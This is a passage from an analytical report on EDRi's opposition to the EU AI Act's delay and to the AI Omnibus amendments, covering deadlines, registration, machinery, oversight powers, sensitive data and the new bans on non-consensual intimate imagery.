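Five days after this assurance, EDRi joined 42 other organisations and nine individuals in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They asked the Commission to enforce the Act instead of reopening it, and to base any change on evidence, an impact assessment and a public consultation. They called industry's argument "especially regrettable" because they held industry mainly responsible for the late standards. The September letter repeated this accusation.

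The evidence for that accusation is thin. The July letter gives no source for it, and the September letter cites Corporate Europe Observatory's research on industry influence. Holding many seats on a committee does not show that companies slowed it down. Companies did stand to gain from late standards, and a large group can delay the work of a body that decides by consensus. Jan Ellsberger, the head of ETSI, another European standards organisation, said that standards come faster when industry is more committed. But proving that companies stalled on purpose would require knowing who objected to what in the meetings, and the minutes are confidential.

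The short timetable is a simpler explanation for the delay. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission now hopes to reduce that to four. The original timetable allowed a little over three years between the first request, in May 2023, and the start of the Annex III duties. For the first of those years, the experts had no final law to work from. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but it did not blame companies. Industry probably shares the responsibility, since it does much of the drafting, but the timetable would have been very tight even if companies had been willing.

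EDRi and its allies had a stronger argument in the September letter, where they called on the Commission to find alternatives to waiting. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. This would also have given public bodies more of the work, as EDRi had wanted since the draft Act. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any because it valued the consensus that standard-setting produces, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Common specifications would also have taken time and might not have been ready by August 2026, but the Commission could have started on them in early 2025, when it saw how much was wrong with the draft standards.

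In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, as part of the AI Omnibus. The amended Act sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as hiring, welfare and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |

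EDRi's paper on the AI Omnibus gives the first delay as 15 months, but the correct figure is 16. Industry got less than the two years it had asked for. The Commission is using some of the extra time to consult, until 15 January 2027, on a template that deployers will have to use for their fundamental rights impact assessments under Article 27.

### A hiring tool sold in November 2027

The delay has a lasting effect because of Article 111. Under that article, the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after it.

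Suppose that in November 2027 a company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is an Annex III system, but because it reached the market before 2 December, the company doesn't have to meet the requirements on data quality, risk management or human oversight. The employer who uses the tool is also exempt. A competitor that launches a nearly identical tool in January 2028 has to comply in full. An applicant whom the older tool rejects in 2029 can still rely on data protection and equality law. The Act's bans also still apply, so the tool must not be used to infer her emotions from a video interview. But she doesn't get the extra protection that the high-risk rules were meant to provide.

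Under the original timetable, the company would have had to launch before August 2026 to get the same exemption. By delaying the rules, lawmakers gave companies 16 more months to prepare and also exempted every private-sector tool launched in those months for as long as its design stays much the same.

It is uncertain how long the exemption will last. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment. An exempt tool may never have had such an assessment, so it is unclear what to compare the change with. Replacing the underlying model would probably count, while fixing a bug would not. AI products change quickly, and many of these tools may need a redesign within a few years, which would end the exemption. But a company could put off improvements to keep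 it. A company that designed its tool for public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if it changes nothing.

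## The AI Omnibus: EDRi's objections and the final text

Besides setting new dates for high-risk systems, the AI Omnibus changes what providers must disclose, which products the Act covers directly and how public bodies obtain documents. It also adds two bans. EDRi asked lawmakers to reject the whole Omnibus.

### Eight months from proposal to law

EDRi began its campaign before the Commission published its proposal. Leaked drafts prompted EDRi's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return*, a joint statement that warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The statement had 127 signatories when the European Network Against Racism (ENAR, 2025) published it on 13 November 2025, and the number later rose to 133. The Commission went ahead with its proposal on 19 November.

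EDRi wanted lawmakers to reject the Omnibus outright. As a fallback, its *AI Omnibus* (2026), a post of 11 February, asked them at least to keep a registration duty that the Commission wanted to delete, to refuse the delay, to protect the powers of fundamental rights bodies and not to give larger companies the privileges of small ones. In March the Parliament and the Council, where the governments sit, settled their negotiating positions. On 15 April, just before the final talks, 41 organisations and experts again called for rejection in EDRi's *EU lawmakers must safeguard the AI Act* (2026).

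The institutions reached a deal on 7 May. In June, nine organisations, including Access Now and Amnesty International, reviewed each change in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) and urged members of the European Parliament to vote against the deal. The Parliament approved it that month by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council agreed on 29 June, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, had predicted that adoption in June would make this one of the fastest procedures for a digital law in a decade.

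### The objection to the procedure

The Commission described the Omnibus as "targeted simplification measures", according to the law firm Cooley. EDRi complains that the Commission used this label to avoid the checks that a substantive change requires. The Commission carried out no impact assessment and relied heavily on meetings with industry. It also reopened the high-risk rules before they had applied, so nobody had evidence of how they worked. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, the full text of the April letter, accuses the Commission of breaking its own Better Regulation commitments. The Commission did issue a call for evidence in autumn 2025, which EDRi answered, so the dispute is mainly about the quality of the consultation.

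Standards and national authorities were late, so the Commission and the lawmakers had to act before August 2026, and a full impact assessment might well have taken longer. This is a good argument for passing the new dates quickly, but not for putting the provisions on machinery, staff training and sensitive data in the same law. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties first and debated the rest at the usual speed.

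EDRi is also worried about the precedent. If companies can get a law rewritten after it is adopted but before it first applies, they have a reason to lobby instead of preparing. More revisions may follow, since the Commission has already consulted on a wider "fitness check" of its digital laws, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The EU's data protection authorities shared EDRi's concern about the content. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) reports that they supported the aim of reducing burdens but warned in January that simplification must not weaken fundamental rights.

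Lawmakers did improve the proposal in one important way. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. The Council and the Parliament both rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers change the Act a second time.

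### A tool that sorts benefit applications

Suppose a company sells welfare offices a tool that sorts the documents in incoming benefit applications, putting payslips in one folder and tenancy agreements in another. Welfare is on the Annex III list, but Article 6(3) allows a provider to conclude that its tool is not high-risk if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. This tool probably qualifies, because the recitals of the 2024 Act give classifying incoming documents as an example of such a task.

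The provider makes this decision alone, so Article 49(2) of the 2024 Act requires it to register the tool in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to delete that duty, which would have left only an internal record that authorities could request. The final law keeps registration but removes two entries from the form.

| What the public can see about the tool | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
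|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its name and intended purpose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which Article 6(3) condition the provider relies on | Yes | No | Yes |
| A short summary of the provider's reasons | Yes | No | No |
| The countries where it is available | Yes | No | No |

Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, the full text of the February letter, argued against the Commission's proposal on behalf of 60 signatories, including Norway's equality ombud. It said that without a register, authorities would not know which companies had exempted themselves, and so whose records to request. A company that abused the exemption could undercut an honest competitor. People affected by a system could not find out about the exemption or challenge it. The Commission itself estimated that the change would save each company €100, based on at most two and a half hours of work.

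By April both the Council and the Parliament had put registration back. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) credits civil society with this success. The timing is consistent with this, since the letter went out shortly before lawmakers settled their positions, but lawmakers may have had their own reasons.

The remaining entry is less useful than the original. A benefit claimant in Lisbon can look up the company and read that its tool supposedly performs a narrow procedural task, and what the tool is for, but the entry doesn't show whether it is on sale in Portugal or why the company thinks the condition applies. Those reasons matter if the tool does slightly more than sort applications. It might send every application with an unrecognised document to the back of the queue, so that some people wait longer for their money. A summary of the reasons could have shown whether the company had considered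 this.

The letter had also warned that nobody would notice if one country had 3,000 exempt systems and another had six. The database still won't show this, because it no longer records where each system is available.

In the recitals of the EU's amending regulation, lawmakers replied that such systems pose no significant risk, so a shorter entry is proportionate, and that authorities can still request the full assessment. This is a reasonable answer for authorities, who will at least know whom to ask, but it does not help the claimant. If the whole registration costs €100, a company also saves almost nothing by leaving out a list of countries it already has.

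### Machinery and the meaning of "safety"

Annex I divides product safety laws into two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the duties apply mostly through the product's own legislation. The Omnibus moves machinery from Section A to Section B.

EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a machine can also monitor workers, set their pace or treat some of them worse than others. It blames the change on pressure from industry and the German government. The best reply is that the Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's own, including those on risk management, data and human oversight, and that give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties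 for other Annex I products begin, so there should be no gap if the Commission is on time. The final change is also much narrower than the Parliament's original position, which, as Cuatrecasas points out, was to move every product law in Section A.

That reply is stronger for manufacturers' duties than for employers' duties. The provisions that the Commission must reflect do not include the Act's duties for deployers, such as telling workers that a high-risk system will be used on them. Some workplace software should remain covered anyway, because Annex III lists AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or evaluates their performance. But when a system falls under both annexes, lawmakers specified how to treat it only if the product is in Section A.

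EDRi's fear that other sectors will follow has some basis in the text. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the Act's requirements because the products' own laws already offer equivalent protection. The Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection, but it will decide what counts as equivalent.

Lawmakers also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps to decide whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as optimisation, convenience and quality control. If the warehouse with the aggression camera bought self-driving forklifts, the software that brakes for pedestrians would clearly be a safety component, but software that only finds the quickest route would not. EDRi expects that companies will describe risky systems as serving only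 these non-safety purposes.

A route planner whose failure could send a forklift into a walkway is still a safety component, whatever the company's manual calls it. EDRi accepts that this safeguard is important. Its concern makes more sense for harm that occurs when nothing has failed. For example, software that makes people lift boxes so quickly that they injure their backs may be working as its designers intended.

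### Who can ask for the documents

The 2024 version of Article 77 of the AI Act gave equality bodies the power to demand documentation about a high-risk system. Under the amended article, they must ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide the documents and, if necessary, obtain them from the company or public body concerned. EDRi expects this to cause delays and make oversight less independent, especially where the system belongs to the police or a migration authority.

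The change helps companies, which deal with one authority instead of several, and it lets a small equality body rely on a larger organisation to get the documents. Lawmakers also confirmed that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. The change may therefore make little difference to a data protection authority, which has strong investigative powers of its own.

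An equality body without such powers is worse off because it must rely on the market surveillance authority, which has to act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. In a country that has not designated an authority, the equality body has nobody to ask. In Hungary, an equality body that wanted documents about a welfare system might have to request them from the Minister for Enterprise Development, a member of the government whose system it was investigating. Of the changes to the Act's oversight, EDRi's objection to this one seems strongest.

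### Bias checks, smaller firms and staff training

Testing whether a hiring tool rejects candidates from an ethnic minority more often than others usually requires knowing the candidates' ethnicity. Data protection law restricts the use of such data. The 2024 Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need the data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends the exception to deployers, to AI models and to systems that are not high-risk.

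EDRi fears that companies will come to treat sensitive data as a normal part of AI development. It adds that advanced AI tools can often re-identify people in pseudonymised data, and that regulators will find it harder to spot misuse in systems that are subject to few other requirements under the Act. ECNL notes that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to address discrimination. But systems that are not high-risk can also discriminate, and lawmakers give the example of tools that score applications for permits and licences.

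The conditions are also fairly strict. A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It may not pass the data on, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The Commission had proposed a looser necessity test, which the Council and the Parliament tightened to "strictly necessary". EDRi is right that somebody has to check compliance with these conditions, but data protection authorities can do so whether or not a system is high-risk.

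The Omnibus also gives some of the privileges of small companies to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million. They may now submit simplified technical documentation. EDRi argues that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of its products, since a firm with a few hundred staff can sell surveillance software across Europe. Lawmakers answer that growing companies need proportionate rules and that the required level of protection stays the same.

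For small mid-caps, the lower fines may matter more than the shorter forms. For most breaches of the Act, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, it is now the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million, down from €15 million. The lower limit does not apply to breaches of the Article 5 bans.

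The Commission wanted to abolish companies' duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI responsibly. The Parliament insisted on keeping a duty, but companies now only have to "support the development" of literacy instead of ensuring a sufficient level. EDRi says that poorly trained staff will be less able to challenge a system's output, for instance when it recommends refusing a benefit. That is a fair concern about welfare offices, but the duty applies to every company that uses AI, for example a bakery with a chatbot. The original duty was not very demanding either, since companies only had to ensure literacy "to their best extent". For high-risk systems, deployers will still have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

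The final text keeps fundamental rights impact assessments, which some in industry had wanted to remove. Deployers may now refer to or copy from their existing data protection impact assessments where these cover the same ground. EDRi worries that some will simply paste in the old document. A data protection assessment tends to concentrate on data security, and it can miss harms that come from automation itself or from data that is not personal. ECNL, which co-wrote the EDRi analysis, had recommended cross-references in its guide to fundamental rights impact assessments, so the concern is possible abuse rather than cross-referencing itself. Copying would be much harder if the final version of the Commission's template asked separately about affected groups and their ability to challenge decisions.

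### The new bans

Two new bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the bans by selling a system for producing such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material.

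EDRi calls these harms "real and severe" but criticises how lawmakers drafted the ban on intimate material. In its view, the idea of intimacy is too broad and the ban could affect sex workers, sexual health information and security research. It also thinks that a developer should not be liable just because somebody jailbreaks a general-purpose system to get round its restrictions.

The final text deals with much of this. The ban applies only where consent is lacking, and the recitals exclude medical uses, cartoonish depictions and nude images of people who cannot be identified. Developers are not responsible for misuse that requires significant technical modification, and their safeguards need only be reasonable for the system. Excessive filtering remains a risk because the provider of a general image generator can rarely tell whether the person in a photo has consented. The easiest way to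 comply is therefore to refuse all such requests, including lawful ones from consenting adults.

EDRi also objects to how the Council and the Parliament introduced the new bans, which they added in March 2026 to a proposal that did not contain them. Article 112 already requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year, and EDRi would have preferred a proper review with a consultation of the people affected. But a review cannot change Article 5 by itself, so the Commission would have had to propose another law, and victims would have waited longer for protection.

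EDRi's stronger objection is that lawmakers were inconsistent. They added these two bans to a simplification law, yet left emotion recognition legal at borders and allowed European companies to keep exporting systems that are illegal to use in the EU. EDRi attributes this to a "selective recognition of harms" that favours victims who get political and media attention.

### The opposite complaint

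EDRi thinks that the Omnibus went too far, but industry complains that the EU is deregulating too slowly, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), which appeared two weeks before the law was published. On this view, the Omnibus mostly delayed the AI Act's requirements. A provider of hiring software will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026, and Cooley tells its clients that the law is "targeted relief, not a general reset".

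This description is fair for most Annex III systems, and it is in tension with EDRi's claim that the Omnibus dismantles safeguards. It is less accurate for machinery, and the extra time may amount to a lasting exemption for tools that reach the market before the new date.

### The Data Omnibus

The other half of the package is still under negotiation, and ECNL considers it the greater threat. The Commission's proposal would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of people's consent, to train AI on personal data they have already collected. Developers could keep sensitive data in a training set if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same information might count as personal for one organisation but not for another that cannot identify anyone from it.

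The definition of personal data matters for the AI Act because a provider cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption for a system that profiles people, and profiling means processing personal data. For example, a company might sell a tool that scores benefit claimants by case number and never see their names. Under the narrower definition, it could argue that it holds no personal data, so its tool does no profiling and it can use the exemption. The argument might fail, since the welfare office knows who the claimants are and the tool would still have to meet one of the Article 6(3) conditions. But the company would initially decide for itself whether the exemption applies, and its public entry in the database would no longer have to include its reasons.

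EU governments agreed their position on the Data Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site Netzpolitik, summarised it as more AI training and less data protection. On 19 November, a year after the Commission's proposal, a coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, trade unions, academics and companies urged lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights to simplification. The French human rights league (LDH) published the appeal as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The signatories argue that redefining well-established concepts would also create more complexity and legal uncertainty, the problems the Commission says it wants to solve.
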